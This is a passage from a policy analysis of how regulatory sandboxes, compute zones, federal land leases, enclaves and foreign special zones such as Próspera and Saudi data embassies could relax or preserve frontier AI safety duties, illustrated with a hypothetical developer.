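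The government's test for choosing laws would be easy to meet. Its guide refers to legislation "acting as a blocker to innovation and growth", and a developer could say that of any duty that delayed a release. Frontier developers could apply, since DSIT wanted "global AI developers" in the Lab as well as start-ups.

Most trials would still have no reason to touch frontier duties. If Tamarack wanted to test an AI agent that handles the legal work of selling a house, ministers might modify the rules that reserve some of this work for qualified people, but they would not need to modify a duty to report the theft of model weights. The danger would come from an order written for the developer rather than the product, such as one that excused a company from risk assessments while it tried out a new model on the public. A clause in the frontier law forbidding ministers to disapply its duties would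 prevent this.

Responsible AI UK warned that core AI development could go ahead without safeguards if the Lab concentrated on sectors that already have regulators. A sandbox can relax duties or help companies understand them, but it cannot create duties that Parliament has not imposed.

### Objections to letting ministers rewrite Acts

The sharpest dispute is over what happens after a successful trial. The government has promised to embed such changes in law quickly. Chris Carr (2026) writes in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that this sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", and he hopes it is. Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators, thinks Parliament has too little time to keep statutes up to date. He points out that e-scooters are still illegal on public roads and pavements, years after the transport department proposed a bill to deal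 with them. The authorities can prosecute riders or ignore them. Ignoring them amounts to enforcement relief without a licence, monitoring or an end date, so a supervised trial would be an improvement.

The House of Lords committee that examines delegated powers has been much warier of such clauses. During the passage of the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, it objected that power was "shifting to an unacceptable extent from the legislature to the Executive" (Hansard, 2025). Ministers narrowed some of the powers and added a requirement to consult. Carr complains that these changes made the Act less useful and that Parliament will have to legislate again sooner as a result.

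Eleonor Duhs, a lawyer who once negotiated data protection law for the British government, sees the Lab as part of the same shift of power. In IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI growth labs proposal*, she warns that trying not to enforce enacted laws could raise constitutional problems. She is right about informal promises of non-enforcement, which is why the government needs an enabling Act. Parliament's consent would largely remove the legal objection. But she also cites a 2021 Lords report which found that Parliament increasingly struggles to understand what legislation will mean in practice, and a broad sandbox power would make that worse.

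Responsible AI UK objects most strongly to the fast route from a trial to permanent law. It relies on the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who found that governments often politicise legal experiments, end them early or evaluate them badly, and that calling something an experiment can create an illusion of objectivity. Even an honest trial is limited by its scale and conditions. If 20 robots with remote operators cause no injuries in Coventry, that is stronger evidence for allowing 20 such robots than for allowing thousands of robots across the country, particularly if the permanent law drops the conditions in the licence.

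The government replies that the bill is "not about deregulation" and that strict safeguards will apply to every trial. DSIT also promised "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny" of permanent changes, but did not specify a procedure. The power would address a real problem for some companies. British shipping law, for instance, assumes that a ship has a master and crew on board, which creates difficulties for Ocean Infinity, the operator of uncrewed vessels featured in the Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*. Such difficulties are a good reason to allow trials, but a weaker one for bypassing Parliament afterwards, when the results are known and the change is no longer urgent.

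The promise of scrutiny is also less reassuring after the Treasury's September announcement. The Treasury told ministers that they do not always need to hold public consultations and encouraged departments to find other ways to hear from the public and experts. Consultation matters more when Parliament cannot amend the text, because it may be the only stage at which an outsider can get a clause changed.

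Responsible AI UK offers a sensible compromise. It thinks a fast procedure is easier to justify for detailed sectoral regulations than for Acts of Parliament, and would prefer it to follow a series of experiments rather than just one. Under this approach, ministers could update a technical standard themselves but would have to return to Parliament to change the 1835 act permanently.

It also wants a much longer list of laws that ministers could never modify, even for a trial. The list includes the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act, freedom of information, copyright, environmental standards, the principles of data protection, and the laws against money laundering and terrorist finance. Britain has no frontier AI law to list, but Responsible AI UK adds a general test that would cover one: ministers should not relax safety standards where harm could be irreversible. Stolen model weights and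 engineered pathogens could cause such harm because neither can be recalled once released.

The same test would restrict some of the government's more ordinary plans. Responsible AI UK gives robotics as an example of irreversible harm, and a delivery robot could kill a pedestrian. But it accepts trials that relax rules requiring a person to do a task. In Coventry, ministers could let a robot do a courier's job while keeping strict standards for its brakes and speed. In radiology, they could not separate the staffing rule from the safety rules as easily, because the trained person is one of the safety measures.

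### South Korea's regulation-free zones

South Korea limits some of its exemptions to certain places. The National Assembly rewrote a statute on regional development in 2018 to create "regulation-free special zones", and the new provisions took effect in April 2019. Despite the name, each zone has exemptions only for particular projects, and other law still applies inside it. Seoul and the two regions around it cannot have such zones, because the programme is also meant to spread industry to the rest of the country.

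A provincial governor or the mayor of a large city draws up a plan with local companies and applies to the Ministry of SMEs and Startups. A committee under the prime minister makes the final decision. The National Assembly has authorised the committee in advance to approve tests that other statutes would forbid, a power British ministers are still seeking.

A company in a zone can get permission to test a product that existing law prohibits or has no suitable standards for. If the product is ready for sale but the law has no standards for it, the company can get a temporary permit instead. Under the original rules, the test permission and the temporary permit each last up to two years and can be extended once, for up to two more. Companies must carry liability insurance and meet safety conditions. The authorities can restrict an exemption that threatens life, health or the environment, and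 can revoke one if the company breaks its conditions.

Several zones have tested products that use AI or could use it. Two of the first seven zones, in July 2019, were Sejong, which tested self-driving vehicles, and Gangwon, which let doctors monitor patients with chronic illnesses remotely. Daegu gained a zone in 2020 for robot arms that work while moving around a factory on a wheeled base, which safety rules had not allowed. These zones did relax safety law, but mostly for risks to people near the machine or under the doctor's care, whom the operator could identify and protect.

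South Korea also runs sandboxes that do not depend on a zone, and companies used them to test delivery robots on pavements. The trials informed a 2023 change to the road traffic law, in which the National Assembly allowed robots with a safety certificate to use pavements generally. Under the British plan, ministers could make this kind of change themselves, by order.

Zone exemptions are poorly suited to the AI Basic Act's safety duties for the largest models. The zone law mainly helps companies that cannot get permission for a product because the rules forbid it or do not provide for it. But nobody needs a permit to train or release a large model in South Korea. The AI Basic Act requires the developer to manage the model's risks, which does not keep the model off the market. The article containing these duties makes no exception for zones.

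The AI Basic Act leaves a small opening because special provisions in other statutes override it. The National Assembly could therefore amend the zone law to let a developer suspend its risk assessments. Without that amendment, the committee would have to stretch a power over product approvals to cover a duty that involves no approval.

Even an express exemption would have limited value if it covered only activity inside the zone. If Tamarack trained a model in Gwangju and sold it to customers in Seoul, the exemption would not cover the sales. Tamarack would also have little reason to ask for an exemption while the science ministry is holding back fines nationwide.

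## Compute zones and federal land: what they relax and what they leave in place

South Korea's zones let companies test products that existing law would otherwise forbid. Compute zones instead help companies build and power data centres, so they mostly relax planning, grid and tax rules. In Britain's AI Growth Zones, the government helps developers get planning permission and a grid connection sooner. It has also promised cheaper electricity for zones in Scotland and parts of northern England, but none of these measures applies to the AI models in the data centres.

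Many American states compete for data centres by exempting servers from sales tax. Such an exemption would save Tamarack a great deal on chips without changing its safety duties.

The US federal government can do more because it owns over a quarter of the country's land. As a landlord, it can set lease conditions that no statute requires. President Biden tried to impose safety conditions on frontier developers this way, and President Trump removed them six months later.

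### Safety conditions in a federal lease

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), directed the defence and energy secretaries each to find at least three sites, if possible, for data centres that could train models near the state of the art. Companies would compete for leases, pay all the costs and own what they built. The target was for the data centres to be fully operating by the end of 2027.

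The leases would have included terms much like frontier safety duties. Tenants would have had to meet federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order expressly required them to protect model weights. The leases would also have required an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute for joint research and evaluations of the models' national security risks and other significant risks, as well as regular assessments of the models' implications for national security.

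In one respect, these terms were broader than the state laws that came later. They covered any model a company developed, ran or stored at the site, regardless of the company's revenue or where it had trained the model. They could have applied to a start-up that rented part of the data centre to run a model.

But a company could avoid all these terms by building on private land. The secretaries could also leave out a term if they judged it did not serve national security or the public interest. The agreement on evaluations was only a promise to cooperate, since the order set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop training or delay a release.

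The order was stricter about electricity. A tenant had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour, and the next administration disliked the order more for this condition than for its security terms.

### What Trump's order changed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's clean-power condition was a climate requirement, but Trump also revoked the order's unrelated protection of model weights and put no security or evaluation condition for models in the new order.

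His order mainly relaxes environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major action before approving it. Agencies can skip the full study for types of action that normally have no significant effect, and Trump told them to find or create more of these "categorical exclusions" for data centres. The order also presumes that a federal grant or loan covering less than half of a project's cost does not make the project subject to NEPA.

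Other provisions speed up permits under endangered species and water laws, and direct the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to modify its regulations on air, water and toxic substances where they affect data centres. A project qualifies if, for instance, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. It does not have to be on federal land, so a company can get much of this relief without entering a zone.

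The revocation is the closest any of these programmes has come to removing a frontier safety duty, but it withdrew only an instruction to put terms into future leases. It left every existing law in place. Agencies can still negotiate security terms with each tenant, though the president no longer requires them to.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. After Trump's order, it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All are part of the American nuclear complex and have land, guards and some heavy electrical equipment.

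Paducah has moved fastest. The Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025, four months after Trump dropped the safety conditions, and announced its partners on 29 July 2026 in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for it. They expect to finish in 2031. Kentucky's Public Service Commission must still approve the power agreement, so a state regulator can delay a project on federal land that the White House strongly supports.

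The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the US nuclear weapons stockpile, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River. The agency stressed that this was not a final award and that permits and safety and security evaluations would still apply (NNSA, 2026). The Department of Energy has meanwhile stopped considering the proposals it had invited for Oak Ridge, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

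Federal land may not save much time. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, describe Army leases of up to 50 years under which developers must carry out NEPA reviews and obey all applicable federal, state and local law. The Army can inspect the site, and the developer must restore the land when the lease ends. Few private landlords require as much. They conclude that building on federal land might be harder and slower than the industry needs.

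RAND's 2026 study *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data centre. The energy equipment would cost about as much as the data centre itself. RAND also recommended formal guidelines for these partnerships that would settle, among other things, who is responsible for security, a question Biden's order had begun to address.

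### Special Compute Zones: power in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a different kind of zone in early 2025, in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. In a "Special Compute Zone", the government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, each using as much power as several large nuclear plants produce. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against the most capable state hackers. Neither Paducah nor Savannah River would be large enough to qualify.

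IFP argues that a market failure gives AI companies a reason to protect their models less well than the country needs. If China steals a frontier model, much of the harm falls on the American public, but the developer counts only its own losses. Strong security also takes money and time, so a developer that invests in it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. These incentives hold even if every company would prefer an industry in which all were secure.

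Faster access to electricity could change that calculation. Suppose building defences good enough to stop a state intelligence service would delay Tamarack by four months. If the zone gave it electricity a year earlier, Tamarack would still be eight months ahead.

The offer is valuable because idle chips are expensive. IFP estimates that an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, cost about $11,250 a year, with the price of the chip and its share of the data centre spread over four years. The electricity to run it cost about $550 a year. A company whose chips are waiting for a grid connection is therefore wasting roughly 20 times what the power would have cost, and will accept demanding conditions to avoid the wait.

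IFP would start with standards that the government already uses:

- The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, at Level 3, which is meant to withstand attackers such as state-sponsored hacking groups.
- The "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services that handle highly sensitive unclassified data.
- The "Optimal" level of the federal zero-trust model, under which each person or program can reach only what a task requires.
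- Federal standards for writing secure software and for hardware that protects sensitive data.

These are much more specific than the EU's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity or the American state laws, which mostly let developers describe their own measures. IFP still thinks they would be insufficient. It wants intelligence agencies to advise operators, screen staff, track equipment on its way to the site, and test security by trying to break in, because a private company could not easily buy that help.

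| Subject | Order 14141 | Order 14318 | IFP's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Federal land | Permit relief on any land, plus leases of federal land | Regions where building is quick, including federal land |
| Power | New clean sources, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear and other steady sources | All sources, with gas important at first |
| Theft of weights | Federal security standards in the lease | No condition | Stricter standards, with help from intelligence agencies |
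| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No condition | Not part of the exchange |

IFP criticized Biden's order for doing too little to speed up permits, insisting on clean energy, and setting security requirements that were too weak. Trump's order partly addressed the first two complaints but did the opposite of what IFP had asked on security.

That makes the exchange harder to revive, because a company will give up little for a faster permit in a zone if the government already offers faster permits everywhere. The government would need to offer something scarcer, and IFP's proposal includes some candidates, such as federal loans for new kinds of power station and Defense Production Act orders that would move a zone's turbines and transformers to the front of the manufacturer's queue.

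The bargain would also bind only the companies that accepted it. Tamarack might guard its weights well in a zone while a rival with its own gas plant guarded similar weights badly in an ordinary industrial park, and a spy would then target the rival. The government would also have less leverage over Tamarack once the power station was running, unless it kept the right to demand its money back, as the Commerce Department did with its chip factory subsidies.

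After training a model in a zone, Tamarack would copy the weights to data centres in other states, and perhaps other countries, to serve customers quickly. IFP wants the conditions to cover the users of a zone as well as its builders, so a contract could require Tamarack to protect every copy. But using the zone would then trigger a duty that applied to the whole company, not just to its work there.

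The frontier laws also cover much that protection against theft does not. A requirement to prevent theft would not make Tamarack find out whether paying customers could use the model to design a pathogen, or whether the model would deceive its own engineers. A Special Compute Zone would add one safety duty to the others and could not replace them.

The most troubling part of the proposal could weaken other people's protections. IFP suggests treating some environmental reviews as classified, which would make it harder for opponents to challenge a project in court. It also suggests that a clause in the Defense Production Act, allowing loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law", might let the government skip NEPA for some projects and override state zoning and environmental rules. IFP acknowledges that skipping NEPA would break with current practice. People living beside a 5-gigawatt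 power complex have a strong claim to know what it emits, and better protection for model weights would not compensate them for losing that information.

IFP does not propose using the clause against state frontier laws. It would be a poor fit because, unlike zoning, which can stop a power station, a duty to publish a safety framework does not prevent anyone from lending money to build one. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by Tim Fist of IFP for rebuilding.tech, also proposes relief only from obstacles to construction.

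### Acid rain and off-grid power stations

Demand for electricity has put pressure on other safety rules. Politicians increasingly want data centres to generate their own power so that households do not pay for new lines and plants. Grist's *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act* reports that Pennsylvania's governor announced a moratorium on AI data centres that don't generate their own power, and the governor of Texas blocked new ones from connecting to the state's grid. Many developers are therefore building "islanded" power stations, which have no connection to the public grid.

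On 16 July 2026, the EPA issued a memo stating that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants that each supply a single data centre. Congress created the programme in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from power stations. The Next Web's *The AI boom needs power and rockets* reports the agency's reasoning that the programme covers electric utilities, and these plants have no public customers. Nearly 60 of them were running or under construction. EPA (2026) presented the memo as part of President Trump's agenda to promote data centres.

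The environmental law group Earthjustice argues in its *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* that the agency has no legal basis for the exemption, citing the breadth of the statutory definitions. But Grist found several experts who agreed with the EPA that the programme had never covered such plants. If they are right, the memo told developers about an existing gap in the law.

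The practical loss is smaller than some headlines suggested. A gas plant gains little freedom to pollute, because natural gas contains very little sulphur and the programme's limits on nitrogen oxides apply to coal plants. But the plant does not have to measure its emissions continuously and report them. Mindy Goldstein, an environmental lawyer at Emory University, told Grist that states can require this monitoring only through the Acid Rain Program or another programme that applies in fewer states. Neighbours and regulators may therefore not learn that a plant is breaking limits that still apply to it.

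Many of those limits still apply. The law firm WilmerHale points out in Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged* that the plants must comply with other parts of the Clean Air Act, including the rules on permits for new sources of pollution. The memo is not a final decision about any particular plant, and state authorities may apply different rules. It is advice on how the EPA reads the law, so it is formally among the weakest kinds of relief. But for a developer choosing equipment, it works much like an exemption as long as no court disagrees.

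A legal duty on frontier AI developers could weaken in the same way. If Congress passed a frontier AI law, the Commerce Department might interpret "frontier developer" narrowly in a memo, perhaps excluding a company that trained models only for its own use. The department would not have to waive any requirement or designate a zone.

### Reactors without a licence from the nuclear regulator

The rules for nuclear power have changed more. An American company normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial reactor. In May 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to set up a pilot programme to authorise privately built test reactors itself, including reactors outside its national laboratories. He wanted at least three to reach a sustained chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Four small reactors, including ones in Idaho and Utah, met the deadline for their first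 tests, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

Another order from the same day directed the department to use its powers to approve private reactors on its own land for AI data centres. NNSA cites that order as one of the reasons for the Savannah River project, which is planned to start with gas and move to nuclear power later. On 1 December 2026, the department also chose Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah to begin drafting agreements for nuclear campuses, which may include data centres.

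The department has its own safety rules and has run reactors for decades, so these reactors are still regulated. The concern is that the pilot has the department both promote and police some private reactors, under a presidential deadline. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it did both jobs for nuclear power. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the industry's safety record, said in August that he had no confidence in the department's oversight.

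Four first tests without a reported disaster are weak evidence about the chance of a rare accident over decades of operation. They show that the department can approve reactors quickly, but people like Lyman were never mainly worried about whether it could.

A president could try something similar with frontier AI by naming a friendlier supervisor for models trained on federal land. For reactors, he could rely on existing statutes that let the Energy Department authorise some of them, but no statute lets a federal department take over California's or New York's powers over AI developers. Congress would have to pass one.

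### Whether a federal enclave is out of the states' reach

The old doctrine of federal enclaves seems to offer a way around that problem. A federal enclave is land that the federal government acquires, with the state's consent, for forts, dockyards and other "needful buildings", and the Constitution gives Congress exclusive power to legislate for it. State law in force when the state gave up its jurisdiction generally continues there as federal law, but laws the state passes afterwards do not apply unless Congress allows them or the state reserved the power to apply them. Congress has allowed some, including state income taxes and workers' compensation laws.

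The three states' frontier acts are much newer than almost any enclave, so a developer might argue that the acts don't cover a model trained in an enclave.

Much federal land is not an enclave, though. The government owns most of its western land roughly as a private landowner would, and state law applies there unless it conflicts with federal law. Since 1940, the law has also presumed that the federal government did not take over a state's jurisdiction without formally accepting it. The Energy Department's nuclear sites mostly date from the 1940s and 1950s, so a developer's lawyers would have to look for a record of acceptance covering the particular parcel. Enclave status may change from one side of a road to the other.

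Two Supreme Court decisions from the same day in 1943 show why it matters whether a state keeps jurisdiction over a military site. California wanted to punish a dairy for selling milk to the Army at Moffett Field for less than the state's minimum price. The court held in *Pacific Coast Dairy* that the state could not penalise sales made there because the field was an enclave. In *Penn Dairies*, the court let Pennsylvania enforce a similar law over milk sold to an army camp because the state had kept jurisdiction over the camp's land.

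*Pacific Coast Dairy* is the best precedent for a developer. The dairy did business throughout California and held a state licence, yet the state could not punish it for what it did inside the enclave. An enclave could therefore make a difference even though the frontier laws bind the company.

Suppose Tamarack trains its next model at a data centre in an enclave. Its published framework promises that two employees must approve any copying of the weights, but staff at the site let one person approve it alone. California sues for breach of the framework. Tamarack could cite *Pacific Coast Dairy* and argue that the state is trying to regulate conduct inside the enclave. California would answer that Tamarack wrote the framework in San Diego, published it to Californians and runs its security from its headquarters. No court has decided such a case, and Tamarack would have at least a respectable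 defence.

That defence would not cover most of Tamarack's other duties, because its managers would write the framework, assess the risks and report to the state from San Diego, and would release the model largely outside the enclave. If Tamarack came under the Illinois act, its auditor might need the federal landlord's permission to see the building.

To get the full benefit, Tamarack would have to move its managers and engineers into the enclave and withhold the model from customers in the three states. Even then, any frontier law that Congress passed would apply inside the enclave. A secrecy clause in its federal lease might help Tamarack more than the land's status, since California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

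An agency could use the lease to close the gap. The Army's requirement to obey "applicable" state law may not be enough, because a law that does not operate in an enclave is arguably not applicable there. A term that names the state's frontier act and requires the tenant to comply with it would avoid that argument.

### AI Now's case against private data centres on public land

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of large technology companies, opposes both special zones for AI and private data centres on public land. It objects that governments give public assets to already dominant companies, while local people live with pollution, demand for water and pressure on electricity prices. Zones can also take decisions away from communities that might have refused. AI Now has also criticised the loosening of nuclear regulation to supply AI companies with electricity.

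The figures for Paducah lend some support to this view. The Energy Department expects an investment of more than $100 billion to create 600 permanent jobs, or about one for every $167 million. It also expects 8,000 construction jobs and surplus electricity for the region, and the partners are paying for the project with private money. Few other tenants are competing for an old nuclear site that is still being cleaned up. Whether Kentucky gets a good deal will depend heavily on the price of power, which the state's utility regulator can still examine.

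AI Now's position has a drawback for frontier safety, because Tamarack can train the same model on private land, where the federal government can't attach conditions to a lease. Such a lease is one of the few ways a president can demand better protection of model weights without waiting for Congress. AI Now could fairly answer that the only president to try it saw his conditions revoked within about six months, before the department had invited offers for Paducah.

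## Territories with their own law, and duties that follow a model across borders

A data centre in a federal enclave is exempt from some state law, but Congress can still legislate for it. Other territories offer companies more legal independence. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would let data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign state's law. Another government could adapt either model to help AI developers avoid safety duties, though neither Honduras nor Saudi Arabia set out to do so.

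### Próspera's choice of rulebooks

In 2013, the Honduran Congress changed three articles of the constitution and passed an Organic Law for "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a pleading in the developer's case against Honduras, describes the zones' powers. Each could write its own regulations, collect taxes, and run its own police, schools and environmental policy. The constitution and Honduras's treaties still applied, and the national government kept control of defence, foreign affairs and elections. A national committee supervised the zones' rules and appointed each zone's chief executive.

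Próspera's developer, an American company founded in 2017, sells land in the zone and charges a fee for governing it. A firm in a regulated industry there can adopt the rules of an approved foreign country, propose its own rulebook, or operate under common law with liability insurance. If the zone treated frontier AI as a regulated industry, an AI company could look for an approved country with no frontier AI law and adopt its rules.

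The zone also has its own system for settling disputes. According to Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera*, disputes over contracts and property must go to arbitration, even if the contract doesn't mention arbitration. The default arbitration centre is the developer's co-claimant in its case against Honduras. The centre can hear disputes over anything that happened inside the zone, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Someone abroad harmed by a model trained there could still try to sue in their own country's courts.

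Próspera matters more as a legal model than as a likely site for frontier AI. Its developer says it has raised just over $166 million, but a frontier data centre costs billions.

### A repealed law and a zone that stayed open

The Honduran Supreme Court rejected three challenges to the zones in 2014. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 on a promise to abolish them. In April 2022, Congress repealed the Organic Law and began removing the zones from the constitution, but it never held the second vote that an amendment requires.

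On 20 September 2024, the court declared both the constitutional changes and the Organic Law unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges were unanimous on this but split eight to seven on making the zones void from the start. The developer says Castro's government had stacked the court.

Próspera continued to operate. In September 2026, it swore in a "civil prosecutor" whose duties include enforcing the zone's rules and collecting unpaid taxes, as Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) reports. Within a week, the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint against him and the official who swore him in, accusing them of treason and usurping public office.

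The developer was not a party to the complaint. The next day, it proposed talks on which rules still applied to its investment, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). It also cited a passage of the 2024 ruling that protects property acquired in good faith, although its pleading had called the court's treatment of investors "nonsensical". In October, the state's chief lawyer said he was open to a settlement but had to enforce the ruling. Companies that came to Próspera for legal certainty therefore cannot be sure which law applies to them.

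### Promises of stability

Honduras had promised investors that the zones' law would last. Congress could repeal the Organic Law only by a two-thirds vote, and in some cases only with a referendum of the zone's inhabitants as well. Under Article 45, the law would continue to protect existing investors for at least ten years after a repeal, or longer if their contracts provided for it. A treaty signed with Kuwait in 2014 guaranteed the zones' law to Kuwaiti investors for at least 50 years. The developer also signed a stability agreement with the state in March 2021.

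The developer is not Kuwaiti, but it claims the 50 years through two "most favoured nation" clauses, one in the Organic Law and one in CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Such clauses entitle an investor to the best treatment the state has promised anyone else.

CAFTA-DR also lets American investors take a dispute to international arbitrators instead of Honduran judges. The case is before a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The tribunal can order Honduras to pay compensation for repealing a statute, but it cannot reinstate the statute.

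The developer wants its rights restored or $1.63 billion in damages. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) gives the older figure of $10.8 billion. The pleading does include a figure of $10.6 billion, but as an estimate of the whole business plan's value. The $1.63 billion claim is almost ten times what the developer says it raised, because it includes expected future profits. It equals roughly 4% of Honduras's annual GDP.

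Honduras has not yet ended or narrowed the case. In February 2025, the tribunal rejected its argument that investors had to go through local courts first, which Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* calls unprecedented. On 19 March 2026, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal decided to hear Honduras's other objections together with the merits, including the objection that Próspera was never lawfully established. It has not decided whether Honduras owes anything.

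Castro's government withdrew Honduras from ICSID in August 2024, but pending cases continued. La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) counted 14 claims against the country. Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026 to reassure investors. According to IISD, Indigenous and human rights groups opposed this because they think the system puts foreign capital ahead of collective rights.

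The same kind of promise could make a frontier exemption hard to withdraw. Suppose a country promises Tamarack 50 years free of any frontier safety law, and Tamarack builds a $20 billion data centre there. Five years later, thieves copy an unreleased model from the site, and parliament considers a law requiring better security and outside audits. Parliament could still pass the law, but Tamarack could then claim compensation for the cost of compliance and the profits it lost through delay, and that claim might exceed the country's annual budget.

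The country would have some defences. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a tribunal rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive. It reasoned that a state normally owes investors no compensation for non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest, unless it has specifically promised them not to regulate. A stability agreement is such a promise. Some treaties also excuse measures that protect essential security, and a law against stolen model weights would fit that exception. Honduras has also raised this defence, and the tribunal expects to examine it when it considers the merits.

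The Honduran case is mixed evidence of how much such promises deter governments. Congress repealed the law despite all of them, but more than four years later the zone is still operating and the state is discussing a settlement. A poorer country, or one with a less determined government, might decide not to legislate.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment on 14 April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains the draft's central idea, the "data embassy", which is a data centre that hosts a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law. Under the draft, a company could not bring in foreign law on its own.

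The draft provides for three kinds of hub. A private hub would hold only the data of a foreign state (the "guest country") that had signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and would run under that state's law. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the guest country would be responsible for the hub's compliance with international law. An extended hub would let private operators host services under a further agreement. In a virtual hub, a provider would store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about the data.

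The draft has little to do with AI safety. O'Connell notes in *KSA* that it mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". It had not become law by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

The law's effect on frontier duties would depend on the guest country. If France signed an agreement that brought in all of its law, the hub might come under the EU AI Act even before its operator sold anything in Europe. If the guest country had no frontier law, the hub would have no frontier duties. That would exempt it from little, because CMS lists Saudi Arabia's own guideline on generative AI as non-binding. The hubs would mainly offer protection from Saudi data law and courts.

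They could also complicate supervision. A second CMS article, *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), warns of tension between companies' home laws and Saudi national interests. For example, after a theft of model weights, a guest country's regulator might want to inspect the computers, but Saudi security officials might refuse to let its staff into the building.

### Laws that reach into an exempt territory

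A territory that promises not to apply its own law cannot stop other countries from applying theirs. The EU AI Act's duties, including those on safety, apply to foreign providers that release models in Europe, even if the training happened abroad. Recital 106 in the Act's preamble states that providers must respect EU copyright rules wherever they train their models, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe through lower copyright standards elsewhere.

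A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. The representative must keep the technical documents for ten years. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. To release such a model in the EU, a company in an exempt zone elsewhere therefore needs a representative willing to take on these duties.

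American developers must also deal with their own state's law. California's SB 53 could still apply if Tamarack had a subsidiary in the zone do the training. The act covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the managers in San Diego who ordered and paid for the run arguably did so. The subsidiary would not count as a small developer either, because the act counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

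Export controls can impose conditions on the zone itself. Under rules from October 2023, American companies need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and dozens of other countries. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved large sales to the Saudi company Humain on condition that Humain met strict security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can cover who uses the chips and how the operator guards them, but they do not normally require a developer to check whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen.

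The Biden administration tried to go further in January 2025 with a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and controlled exports of unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending such a model to a foreign zone would often have needed a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Export restrictions can still affect models directly, and in June 2026 they forced Anthropic to halt access to two models.

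### One model, three uses

Suppose a new company called Saltmarsh puts its staff, managers and chips in a foreign zone with no frontier law and trains a model there. Tamarack trains a model of similar size next door but still runs its business from San Diego.

| Use of the model | Tamarack's duties | Saltmarsh's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the EU | Californian and European | European |
| Released openly | Californian; European unless it excludes the EU | European unless it excludes the EU; perhaps some in New York and South Korea |
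| Used only inside the company | Californian, including summaries of internal risks | Probably none |

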